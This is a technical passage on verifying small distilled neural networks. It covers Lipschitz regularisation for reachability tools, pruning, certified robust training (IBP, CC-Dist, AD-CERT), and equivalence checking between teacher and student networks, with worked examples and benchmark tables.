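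The method is for reachability tools, which compute a set containing every state that a controlled system can reach over time. ReachNN, the main one, approximates the controller by a polynomial and uses sample points to bound the error. This bound is proportional to the controller's Lipschitz constant, L. Fan and colleagues showed the effect by training controllers with different values of L to imitate the same optimal controller. For networks that mix ReLU and tanh, ReachNN proved the property in 18 minutes at L = 9.3. At L = 100 it ran for almost two hours without a definite answer, and at L = 390 it ran for 13 hours.

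The test of Sherlock is more relevant to exact verification because Sherlock handles ReLU controllers and uses mixed-integer programming to bound its approximation error, although its overall reachability result is not exact. Sherlock proved the property in six seconds at each of three Lipschitz constants (L = 8.3, 50 and 93.6), so lowering the constant did not speed up verification in this test.

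A mixed-integer solver must determine which units are active, and a network's Lipschitz constant L is only loosely related to how many units are undecided. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten cuts L tenfold but makes no more units stable. Smaller weights in the earlier layers do help, because they narrow the ranges of the units' inputs, but either change lowers a penalty on L. Fan and colleagues point out that another measure of difficulty could replace the Lipschitz constant, though they tested only the Lipschitz version. For an exact verifier, RS loss would be a natural choice, and the rule for combining the gradients would stay the same.

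The group later built the method into an improved version of ReachNN. In the tool paper, Fan, Huang and colleagues, in *ReachNN*, report results for controllers before and after distillation. The students kept their teachers' activations, so these results do not involve replacing tanh with ReLU, and the verifier is sound but not exact:

| Teacher and student activation | Before distillation | After distillation |
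|---|---|---|
| tanh, first benchmark | Unknown, 76 s | Proved, 70 s |
| tanh, second benchmark | Unknown, 71 s | Proved, 69 s |
| ReLU, sixth benchmark | Proved, 1,126 s | Proved, 12 s |
| ReLU and tanh, sixth benchmark | Proved, 1,410 s | Proved, 674 s |
| ReLU and tanh, obstacle avoidance | Unknown, 12,718 s | Proved, 103 s |

The times exclude distillation, which took about four minutes on average. In the obstacle example, the engineers allowed a regression error of up to 0.4 and set the target Lipschitz constant to zero so that training would lower the constant as far as possible. The tool paper does not give the errors the students reached, so it is unknown how much fidelity to the teacher was lost. In the three cases that began as "unknown", the proof covers only the student, not the teacher.

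### Removing units without changing the output

All the methods so far change the student's function in exchange for speed. Some simplifications cost nothing. The engineer can delete any ReLU that is stably inactive over the whole verification region, and merge any stably active one into the next layer. On [0, 2], the first unit of S is stably active, so the student simplifies from

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 to x − ReLU(x − 1).

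The two formulas agree everywhere in the region but can differ outside it. At x = −2, for example, the first gives −1 and the second gives −2. So the engineer must keep the original student for any use outside the region.

Merging also has a practical drawback, because it gives the student a direct connection from the input to the output that skips the hidden layer. The verifier must support such skip connections, and they can make the network larger. In a layer with n inputs and m outputs, merging k active units removes k(n + m) weights but can add up to nm new ones. With n = m = 100, the network is guaranteed to shrink only if more than 50 units in the layer are stably active.

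Removing stable units speeds up exact verification less than the drop in network size suggests, because the verifier never splits on those units anyway. It does make the linear programs smaller and the bounds faster to compute, which adds up when an engineer verifies many properties over the same region.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, go further by removing some unstable units as well. They use Marabou to prove that a removal is safe. Some unstable units can go without any effect on the output, because later layers cancel their contribution. Others can go at a small cost. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the best straight line in its place has a largest error of

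−l·u / (2(u − l)).

For l = −0.1 and u = 2 this error is 0.048, and for l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.25. Replacing an almost stable unit therefore introduces little error, and each replacement removes a possible split from the verifier's search. The formula gives only the error at the unit itself. Later layers can enlarge it, and errors from several units can add up, so the engineer needs a bound on the change in the final output. For classifiers, Lahav and Katz also consider a weaker condition that allows the scores to change as long as the predicted class never does.

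Their last technique, slicing, divides the input region into parts and simplifies a separate copy of the network for each, since more units are stable in a smaller part. Slicing [0, 2] at x = 1 turns S into two linear functions, x on the left and 1 on the right, so no ReLUs remain. A branch-and-bound verifier would make the same split, but the engineer makes it once and can reuse the result for every later property. As with the cells in Dey and colleagues' controllers, the number of parts grows quickly with the number of inputs.

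Lahav and Katz tested these techniques on ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance and reduced their size by up to 71% while keeping outputs within a set tolerance. Earlier work that removed only units that always output zero had achieved reductions of up to 10%. They did not test distilled students, but the guarantee holds however a network was trained. It requires piecewise linearity, and they describe the extension to other activations as unfinished, so an engineer with a tanh teacher would have to distil it before compressing.

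## Combining distillation with certified training for robust classifiers

Certified training trains the student on the property itself, whereas stabilising units and shrinking weights only make the student easier to verify. At each step, it computes a sound upper bound on the student's worst-case loss over a region and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Two papers from 2026 add a teacher to certified training for image classifiers, but they differ on what the student should copy.

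### Local robustness and the limits of adversarial training

A classifier is locally robust at an image x if it predicts the correct class y at every point in a small box around x. Let fⱼ(x′) be the score of class j at a point x′, and let dⱼ(x′) = f_y(x′) − fⱼ(x′) be the lead of y over class j. The classifier is robust at x exactly when the smallest dⱼ(x′), over all j ≠ y and all x′ in the box, is positive. A box of radius 2/255 lets each pixel value change by up to two of its 255 steps.

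Standard accuracy is accuracy on unchanged test images, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves robust. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the images that an attack finds. That loss is a lower bound on the worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly under an attack of 200 steps with ten restarts. An exhaustive search over the same range of perturbations found a version that the network classified as a two.

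Adversarially trained networks are also very hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10 that classified 73.3% of test images correctly under attack at radius 2/255. An exact verifier with ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. It left most of the others undecided, and many of those may well be robust. Adversarial training controls the network's outputs at the points the attack finds but doesn't limit the ranges of the hidden units, so many ReLUs stay unstable, as in Xiao and colleagues' digit classifier.

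### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues compute the upper bound on the loss with interval arithmetic and call the method interval bound propagation, or IBP. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, its weights W and biases b give a new box with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input box for the next layer.

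Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a radius of 0.1, and a layer that computes

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1.

The new centres are 0.8 and −0.1, and both half-widths are 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. So z₁ lies in [0.5, 1.1] and z₂ in [−0.4, 0.2]. After the ReLU, h₁ lies in [0.5, 1.1] and h₂ in [0, 0.2].

Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by d = h₁ − 3h₂. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1, so it cannot certify the image. The true minimum is 0.5. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the lowest h₁, at (0.5, 0.5), with the highest h₂, at the opposite corner, (0.7, 0.3).

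The cross-entropy loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 0.47 at the true minimum of d and 0.74 at the IBP bound. The simplest form of certified training minimises the loss at the IBP bound. Because r′ depends on |W|, this loss penalises large weights even where their effects cancel, which pushes the network towards functions with tight interval bounds.

Gowal and colleagues tested this on ReLU classifiers trained on labels, using the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues as an exact verifier. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images and the exact verifier certified 32.0%. At radius 2/255, the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%, so exact verification added more at the smaller radius.

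Certified training lowers accuracy. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, standard training reached 51.2% accuracy and adversarial training 48.5%. IBP training at radius 1/255 reached 16.0%, with 6.1% certified accuracy. De Palma notes that the loosest relaxations have worked best in training because their losses are smoother and easier to minimise, so tighter bounds do not solve the problem.

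### CC-IBP: mixing an attack with interval bounds

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, recover part of the lost accuracy by mixing the two kinds of training. Their method, CC-IBP, computes each score difference twice, once at the attacked image and once as an IBP lower bound, and applies the cross-entropy loss to

(1 − α) · d(attacked image) + α · d(IBP lower bound).

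Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives IBP training. In the example, suppose the attack ends at (0.7, 0.3), where d = 0.5. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.2, and the loss is 0.60.

When α is below 1, the loss may not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training. The best α therefore depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues used OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier that is exact for ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, the best balance between standard and certified accuracy was at about α = 0.01 for radius 2/255 and about α = 0.5 for 8/255. As α rose, standard accuracy fell steadily, while certified accuracy could first rise and then fall.

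At radius 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.1% standard and 63.8% certified accuracy, compared with 68.1% and 56.2% for the best published IBP network. The gain was smaller at 8/255, where CC-IBP reached 53.7% and 35.3%, compared with 48.9% and 35.0%. De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in this field. This probably inflates the averages a little, but it does not affect the proof for any single image.

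### CC-Dist: copying the teacher's features

De Palma's 2026 method, CC-Dist, adds an adversarially trained teacher to CC-IBP. The student copies the teacher's features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the final linear layer turns into class scores. Write h for the student's features and hᵀ for the teacher's. The quantity to reduce is the worst-case feature distance,

R(x) = max ‖h(x′) − hᵀ(x)‖² over all x′ in the box.

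Computing R exactly is as hard as verification, so De Palma bounds it from both sides. Suppose the teacher's features at the example image are (1.0, 0):

- **Lower bound.** At the attacked image the student's features are (1.1, 0.2), so the distance is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.
- **Upper bound.** The far end of each interval from the teacher's value is 0.5 for h₁ and 0.2 for h₂, which gives 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29.

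The true value of R is 0.25, at (0.5, 0.5). CC-Dist mixes the two bounds by moving both ends of each interval towards the attacked features. With α = 0.5 the intervals shrink to [0.8, 1.1] and [0.1, 0.2], and the distance becomes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Applying the final layer to these intervals gives 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is exactly the CC-IBP mixture. This is why CC-Dist uses one α for both parts of its loss:

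CC-IBP loss + β · (mixed feature distance),

where β is 5 divided by the number of features.

De Palma tested the method with ReLU teachers and students that shared a seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN-7. The verifier was again OVAL, with up to ten minutes per image. The figures are averages over six runs, and "without" means CC-IBP alone:

| Dataset and radius | Standard, without teacher | Standard, with teacher | Certified, without teacher | Certified, with teacher |
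|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

All the gains exceed the variation between runs except the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255. But the gains are small compared with the accuracy still lost in making a network certifiable. For example, at 8/255 one teacher had a standard accuracy of 78.2% and its student had 55.1%.

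Training with a teacher made the students more accurate and more often provably robust, but they also took longer to verify. De Palma's estimates of total verification time are 55% to 75% higher with a teacher than without.

The teacher's robustness matters, even though the loss uses its features only on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student reached almost the same standard accuracy with an ordinarily trained teacher as with a robust one (81.5% and 81.6%), but its certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%, below the 63.5% that CC-IBP achieved without a teacher. These are single runs, and the run with the ordinary teacher seems to have used a smaller β, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the teacher's robustness.

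### AD-CERT: copying the teacher's outputs under attack

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at the attacked image) + α · (IBP loss),

where KL is the divergence from ordinary distillation, at temperature 1. The true labels appear only in the IBP part.

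The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the divergence is smallest when the student's logits for the two differ by log 8, or about 2.1. In adversarial training on labels, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. The finite target may also keep the weights smaller, and so the intervals narrower, but they did not test that.

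They first ran distillation without IBP, and the results show why the student has to see attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher scored 72.4% under attack. A student that matched it only on unchanged images scored 30.7%, although its standard accuracy was slightly higher than the teacher's. At 8/255, the teacher scored 42.5% and the same kind of student scored 0.5%. Students trained with attacked images scored 73.6% at 2/255 and 41.6% at 8/255. Gradient alignment also targets the low robustness of students trained only on unchanged images.

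For the full method, the closest equivalent without a teacher is MTL-IBP, a sibling of CC-IBP that mixes the adversarial and IBP losses instead of the score differences. All the networks are ReLU CNN-7s, and α,β-CROWN was the verifier:

| Dataset and radius | Standard, MTL-IBP | Standard, AD-CERT | Certified, MTL-IBP | Certified, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
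| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% | 53.7% | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% | 40.1% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

The MTL-IBP figures are a demanding baseline because they come from *CTBENCH* (2024), a library that retrained earlier methods with careful tuning. After this retraining, the claimed advantages of recent methods shrank considerably. The large gain in standard accuracy on TinyImageNet may be due partly to the settings as well as the teacher, because Melis and colleagues lowered α and widened the attack for that dataset.

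An ordinarily trained teacher did less harm here than in CC-Dist, lowering certified accuracy from 35.9% to 35.4% at 8/255. The two results are not directly comparable because De Palma's test was at 2/255.

### Features or outputs?

The papers reach opposite conclusions. De Palma tried distilling outputs and found it worse than distilling features: 63.7% certified compared with 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 35.2% compared with 35.5% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues re-ran CC-Dist in their own software and found it worse than AD-CERT, by as much as 5.4 points. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in that order:

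| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist, as first published | CC-Dist, re-run | AD-CERT, same set-up as re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6 / 70.7 / 64.6 | 81.0 / 70.0 / 59.8 | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.1 / 36.8 / 35.5 | 54.3 / 35.7 / 34.6 | 53.5 / 36.5 / 35.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.8 / 32.3 / 27.9 | 43.8 / 32.7 / 23.6 | 41.4 / 30.7 / 27.7 |

The two findings disagree less than they appear to, and both can be correct, because De Palma did not test AD-CERT's way of distilling outputs. De Palma's version compared the teacher's outputs with the CC-IBP mixture, which includes interval bounds, at a temperature of 20. It also kept the full CC-IBP loss on the true labels. AD-CERT does not compare the teacher's outputs with the interval bounds, and it uses them instead of the labels in the adversarial part of the loss.

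The re-run's lower certified accuracy is harder to explain. The re-run reproduced CC-Dist's standard accuracy and accuracy under attack to within about a point, but its certified accuracy was more than four points lower on two of the three benchmarks. At 2/255, it was even lower than De Palma's result for CC-IBP without a teacher. The average across De Palma's six runs was uncertain by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

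Melis and colleagues point to the teacher as the main remaining difference. De Palma had trained several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student, while the re-run mostly used ready-made ones. Melis and colleagues tested four teachers at 8/255, and CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 34.8%. AD-CERT was ahead by 0.8 to 1.5 points with every teacher. But the re-run came closest to the published result at 8/255, and they did not repeat the test at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet, where the unexplained gap is.

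Other differences could also matter. The re-run averaged the weights over the later part of training and handled batch normalisation differently. On TinyImageNet it also used AD-CERT's wider attack and weighted the robust loss at 0.7, apparently leaving the rest for an ordinary loss on unchanged images. CC-Dist has no such term after its first epoch. The verifiers also differed, with the re-run allowing 400 seconds for branch-and-bound while OVAL had 600 seconds per image. A shorter limit would hurt CC-Dist more if its students take longer to verify. Running α,β-CROWN on De Palma's released networks would show how much of the gap comes from the verifier.

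The 5.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence about copying features versus outputs in general. AD-CERT's best results are 0.3 to 0.5 points above the published CC-Dist figures in certified accuracy and 1.4 to 3.7 points below them in standard accuracy. The evidence better supports the conclusion that copying features favours standard accuracy, while copying outputs under attack favours certified accuracy.

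### What carries over to smooth teachers

In the main experiments of both papers, the teacher and student have the same architecture and both use ReLU. They test whether a student can benefit from what a robust teacher has learned, and involve neither compression nor a change of activation. De Palma's appendices come slightly closer:

| Teacher → student | Dataset and radius | Verifier | Certified, without teacher | Certified, with teacher |
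|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ResNet-18 variant → ReLU CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | OVAL (exact) | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| tanh CNN-7 → tanh CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN (not exact) | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| ReLU ResNet-18 variant → same | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN (not exact) | 52.9% | 53.6% |

The first row is the only test in which the teacher and student have different architectures. That teacher was more accurate and more robust than the CNN-7 teacher, but its student did worse than the CNN-7 teacher's student, which had 27.4% certified accuracy. Training also lasted 30 passes through the data instead of 100, so the difference in architecture may not be the cause. The second row's teacher is smooth, but so is its student, which OVAL could not process.

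AD-CERT works unchanged with a smooth teacher and a small ReLU student because it uses only the teacher's class probabilities. CC-Dist is harder to apply because the teacher and student must have the same number of features, and a ReLU feature can't be negative. If a tanh teacher's feature is −0.6, the closest the student can get is 0, which leaves a squared error of 0.36 however long it trains. Comparing the teacher's features with a trained linear function of the student's could avoid both problems, though neither paper tried this. Interval arithmetic can bound that function as easily as it bounds the features themselves.

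These two papers didn't measure fidelity either, but the accuracies give a lower bound on how often teacher and student disagree. De Palma's teacher and student at 8/255 differ in standard accuracy by 23 points, so they must choose different classes on at least 23% of the test images.

The losses also discourage fidelity inside the box, because both compare the student at a changed image with the teacher at the original one. This trains the student to stay constant where the teacher may vary. A faithful student would match the teacher at the same changed image, but training for this lowered certified accuracy by about half a point in CC-Dist and 0.8 points in AD-CERT.

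A certificate from either method applies only to the student. Extending it to the teacher would require a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs throughout each box, and neither paper gives one.

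## Proving a worst-case bound on the difference between teacher and student

Several tools can compute an upper bound on how far the outputs of two ReLU networks differ anywhere in the verification region. If the teacher is smooth, the computation has to handle the curved activation functions that distillation was meant to avoid, so it is unclear whether using the student saves any work.

### Two definitions of equivalence

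Let X be the verification region. A teacher T and a student S are ε-equivalent on X if

‖T(x) − S(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

The norm ‖·‖ is usually the largest absolute difference over the outputs, though some tools use the sum of these differences. In the running example on [0, 2], the smallest ε that works is 0.238. The gap reaches this value at x = 1, where the student outputs 1 and the teacher outputs 0.762.

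Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on X if they choose the same class at every input:

argmaxⱼ Tⱼ(x) = argmaxⱼ Sⱼ(x) for every x in X.

Neither definition implies the other. If the teacher's scores are (1.00, 0.99) and the student's are (0.99, 1.00), the outputs differ by only 0.01 but the classes differ. If the scores are (10, 0) and (1, 0), the classes agree but the outputs differ by 9. ε-equivalence does guarantee the same class wherever the teacher's top score leads by more than 2ε, because each score differs by at most ε between the two networks, so the lead can shrink by at most 2ε.

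### Joining both networks on one input

Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020), in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*, put both networks into a single mixed-integer program:

1. Create one set of input variables x and restrict it to the region.
2. Encode the teacher on x, which gives outputs t, and the student on the same x, which gives outputs s.
3. Ask the solver to maximise the violation. For ε-equivalence this is ‖t − s‖. For top-1 equivalence it is the student's highest score minus the student's score for the teacher's class.

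The networks are equivalent if the maximum is at most ε in the first case, or at most zero in the second. Otherwise the solver returns the input with the largest violation. Mixed-integer programs do not allow strict inequalities, so the top-1 encoding considers only inputs where the teacher's top score leads by at least a small fixed amount. A proof of top-1 equivalence therefore does not cover near ties.

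Their teacher was a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input pixels and hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They distilled four ReLU students from it, with 30 or 36 units in one to three layers. For each student, they used the exact solver Gurobi to search for the largest region around each of five typical images in which the student was top-1 equivalent to the teacher. These runs took one to 30 minutes. When they allowed every possible image, the solver found a disagreement within a minute for every pair they tested, so equivalence is a realistic goal only on restricted regions. The student with three layers of 12 units had smaller regions of agreement than students with 36 units in one or two layers.

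An SMT solver can handle the same joint problem. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) uses Z3, which is exact for the piecewise-linear networks they tested. They cite distillation as a motive, but their pairs were separately trained networks or altered copies, not teachers and students. Z3 took about three minutes to prove top-1 equivalence for two classifiers of ten-bit strings, with 35 and 30 hidden units, but proved nothing for larger pairs within the ten-minute limit. They also compared three versions of a six-input lane-keeping controller, saved at different points in training. Z3 timed out on every pair, even when the outputs were allowed to differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1.04 to 1.04. It took 30 seconds to bound the difference between a digit classifier and a copy with one of its 7,960 parameters changed, but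 timed out when two were changed.

### Enumerating the linear pieces

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) replaced the general-purpose solver with a method that follows sets of inputs through the networks. Its tool, NNEquiv, represents each set as a star set, which contains all points c + Gα, where c is a centre, G is a matrix, and α satisfies linear inequalities. The tool sends the input region through the teacher and splits it at each ReLU whose input can change sign, so the teacher is linear on each resulting piece. It then sends the original inputs in each piece through the student and splits the piece further in the same way. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same α, so their difference is also linear, and a linear program finds its maximum.

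Doing this exactly took 54,390 seconds in total on nine test problems. Starting with rough bounds and splitting only where they failed cut the total to 1,553 seconds. Four of the problems compared ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance with retrained or distilled versions. NNEquiv took 85 and 109 seconds to prove that no output of the two distilled students differed from the teacher's by more than 0.05. The mixed-integer method took 320 seconds for one student and had not finished the other after three hours. On digit classifiers, which have 64 inputs instead of five, the mixed-integer method was faster in four cases out of five.

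This approach can run into numerical trouble when the student closely matches the teacher. If their ReLUs switch at almost the same inputs, the splits leave very thin regions between the two boundaries. Teuber and colleagues found that linear-programming solvers can give wrong answers on such regions, so they rechecked those cases with exact rational arithmetic.

The same paper proves that ε-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for a property of a single ReLU network. A later paper, described below, proves that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. Comparing two ReLU networks is thus in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying one, although the joint problem contains the unstable units of both.

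### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The methods above analyze each network separately and compare the results at the end. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the networks at every layer. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the benefit with two one-weight networks, 2.1x and 2x, on [−1, 1]. Subtracting their ranges, [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], gives [−4.1, 4.1]. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, whose range is [−0.1, 0.1].

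For larger networks, write hᵀ and hˢ for the outputs of matching layers in the teacher and the student, and Δ for hᵀ − hˢ. Leaving out the biases, the inputs to the next layer differ by

Wᵀhᵀ − Wˢhˢ = WᵀΔ + (Wᵀ − Wˢ)hˢ.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference introduced by the current layer's weights. If two inputs to a ReLU differ by δ, its outputs differ by between 0 and δ. When the weights are nearly the same, both terms stay small.

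Paulsen and colleagues used ReluDiff to compare ReLU networks with copies whose weights were rounded from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties on networks with up to 4,096 units, while neither of the two single-network verifiers they tried proved more than 413. Those verifiers could not show that a network was equivalent to itself, which ReluDiff did in under a second. *NEURODIFF*, from the same group, tightened ReluDiff's approximations.

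*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents VeryDiff, the most developed tool in this line. VeryDiff uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. The shared variables encode the fact that both networks receive the same input. VeryDiff is sound, but it refines its bounds only by splitting the input region and is not guaranteed to reach an answer.

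Teuber and colleagues compared it with other tools on ReLU networks and pruned copies of them. The table shows how many ε-equivalence questions each tool settled within two minutes:

| Tool | Exact? | Collision avoidance: proved | Collision avoidance: refuted | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | No | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | Can be | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
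| Marabou | Yes | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | In principle | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| Mixed-integer method | Yes | 16 | 3 | – | – |

(There were 306 questions for collision avoidance and 701 for digits. All tools ran on a single processor core, which handicaps α,β-CROWN because it normally uses a graphics card.)

The tool without a completeness guarantee proved the most properties. Tracking the difference only partly explains this. When Teuber and colleagues switched off difference tracking, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the collision-avoidance properties, compared with 150 before. Those networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input region accounts for most of the proofs. On the digit networks, which have 784 inputs, switching it off reduced the number of proofs from 352 to 23.

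Tracking the difference does not help prove top-1 equivalence, and on one set of digit networks it reduced the number of proofs from 895 to 885. A bound on the difference is useful only if the teacher's lead is known to be larger than the bound, but top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the lead is close to zero. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the second network to choose the same class only where the first network's confidence reaches a threshold. A confidence of 90% means a lead of at least log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, over every other class. If the second network's lead is never more than 2.2 smaller, it must choose the same class. On small ReLU classifiers of particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 of 1,600 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. The cases covered large parts of the input space, and 1,427 of them had counterexamples.

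### Why a new architecture loses the advantage

Differential verification relies on each unit having a counterpart with similar weights in the other network. For example, reversing the order of the student S's two hidden units gives a copy that computes the same function. On [0, 2], bounding the two networks separately by interval arithmetic puts their difference in [−3, 3]. Tracking the difference unit by unit with the formula above gives the wider interval [−6, 4], because the method pairs x + 1 with x − 1. With the units in matching order, it gives exactly zero.

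VeryDiff's zonotopes would do better than plain intervals here, but experiments show the same tendency. Teuber and colleagues measured how much tracking the difference sped up VeryDiff on small rice-grain classifiers and their pruned copies. When the weights of the two networks differed by less than 20 in total, the median speed-up was more than 100-fold. The speed-up shrank as the difference grew, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two. In the 2021 experiments, ReluDiff was fast on networks with rounded weights, which differed by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained networks, whose weights differed by 0.48 on average, it timed out for small values of ε.

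A student trained from random weights need not learn the teacher's features in the same positions, and a smaller student has too few units to match them all. VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers and pads narrower layers with zeros. If a layer has 100 units in the teacher and 30 in the student, 70 of the teacher's units are compared with zeros, so their "difference" is their entire output. Recent work mostly compares closely matched networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) both compare a network with itself on two different inputs, so the weights are identical. *SimCert* (2026) compares networks with compressed versions of themselves and also attributes its tighter bounds to small weight differences, but its certificates are probabilistic.

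When a small student's architecture differs from the teacher's, the engineer can therefore use only the general joint methods. The distilled pairs in the experiments above have at most a few hundred ReLUs per network, and all the teachers use ReLU.

### What changes when the teacher is smooth

If the teacher uses tanh, the joint problem contains all the teacher's tanh units as well as the student's ReLUs, so none of the exact methods above applies. The theoretical obstacle also returns, because a student that always outputs zero is a valid ReLU network, and it is ε-equivalent to T exactly when T's outputs stay between −ε and ε. A general exact method for comparing tanh networks with ReLU students would therefore also decide properties of tanh networks, a problem that Isac and colleagues showed to be equivalent to Tarski's open problem.

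Sound upper bounds on the gap are still possible. The simplest way is to divide the region into cells, bound the two networks separately in each cell, and subtract. If all of [0, 2] is one cell, the student's range is [0, 1] and the teacher's is [0, 0.964], so the bound is 1, because the method compares the student's value at x = 2 with the teacher's at x = 0. With 20 equal cells the bound is 0.284, from the cell [0.9, 1], where the student can reach 1 and the teacher can be as low as 0.716. With 200 cells it is 0.243.

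A better method puts straight lines above and below the teacher's curve in each cell and keeps x as a shared variable. On [0, 2] tanh bends downwards, so the chord between the ends of a cell lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. With a single cell, the chord is 0.482x. The student's largest lead over this line is 1 − 0.482 = 0.518, at x = 1. The two methods compare as follows:

| Equal cells on [0, 2] | Bound from separate ranges | Bound from lines with shared x |
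|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.274 |
| 7 | 0.341 | 0.245 |
| 20 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| 200 | 0.243 | 0.238 |

Three cells with lines give a tighter bound than 20 cells with separate ranges. With lines, the bound for 20 cells matches the true gap because x = 1 is then the end of a cell, where the chord touches the curve. In general, the excess over the true gap shrinks in proportion to the cell width for separate ranges and to the square of the cell width for lines.

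### The cost of splitting in d dimensions

Splitting each of d inputs into 20 parts gives 20ᵈ cells. For five inputs, that is 3.2 million cells, which take about 53 minutes to check at a millisecond each. Splitting each input into 200 parts gives 320 billion cells, which take ten years. With ten inputs, even 20 parts per input give about 10 trillion cells. Using lines instead of separate ranges slows this growth but does not eliminate it. With five inputs, cutting the excess tenfold using separate ranges takes ten times as many parts per input, and so 100,000 times as many cells. Using lines, it takes about 3.2 times as many parts per input, and so 316 times as many cells.

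Equal cells are also wasteful. Proving a gap of at most 0.25 from separate ranges on [0, 2] takes at least 37 equal cells but only seven cells of suitable widths, the narrowest just to the left of x = 1. Practical verifiers therefore split only where the current bound is too weak. A grid over an image's hundreds of pixels is infeasible, so the verifier has to split the input ranges of individual units instead. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many of the teacher's curved units matter to the bound, which distillation does not reduce.

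### Piecewise-linear envelopes with an exact solver

One way to split units is to replace each tanh with a thin piecewise-linear band that contains the curve and give the joint problem to a mixed-integer solver. The solver finds the exact largest gap between the student and anything in the band. Because the band contains the curve, this gap can't be smaller than the true one.

In the running example, the solver uses seven cells and returns an upper bound of 0.245, attained at x = 1. Evaluating both networks at that point gives a gap of 0.238, so the worst-case gap is between 0.238 and 0.245. The engineer learns this without solving the smooth problem exactly. This evaluation is essential because the relaxed problem may contain violations that the real teacher does not have.

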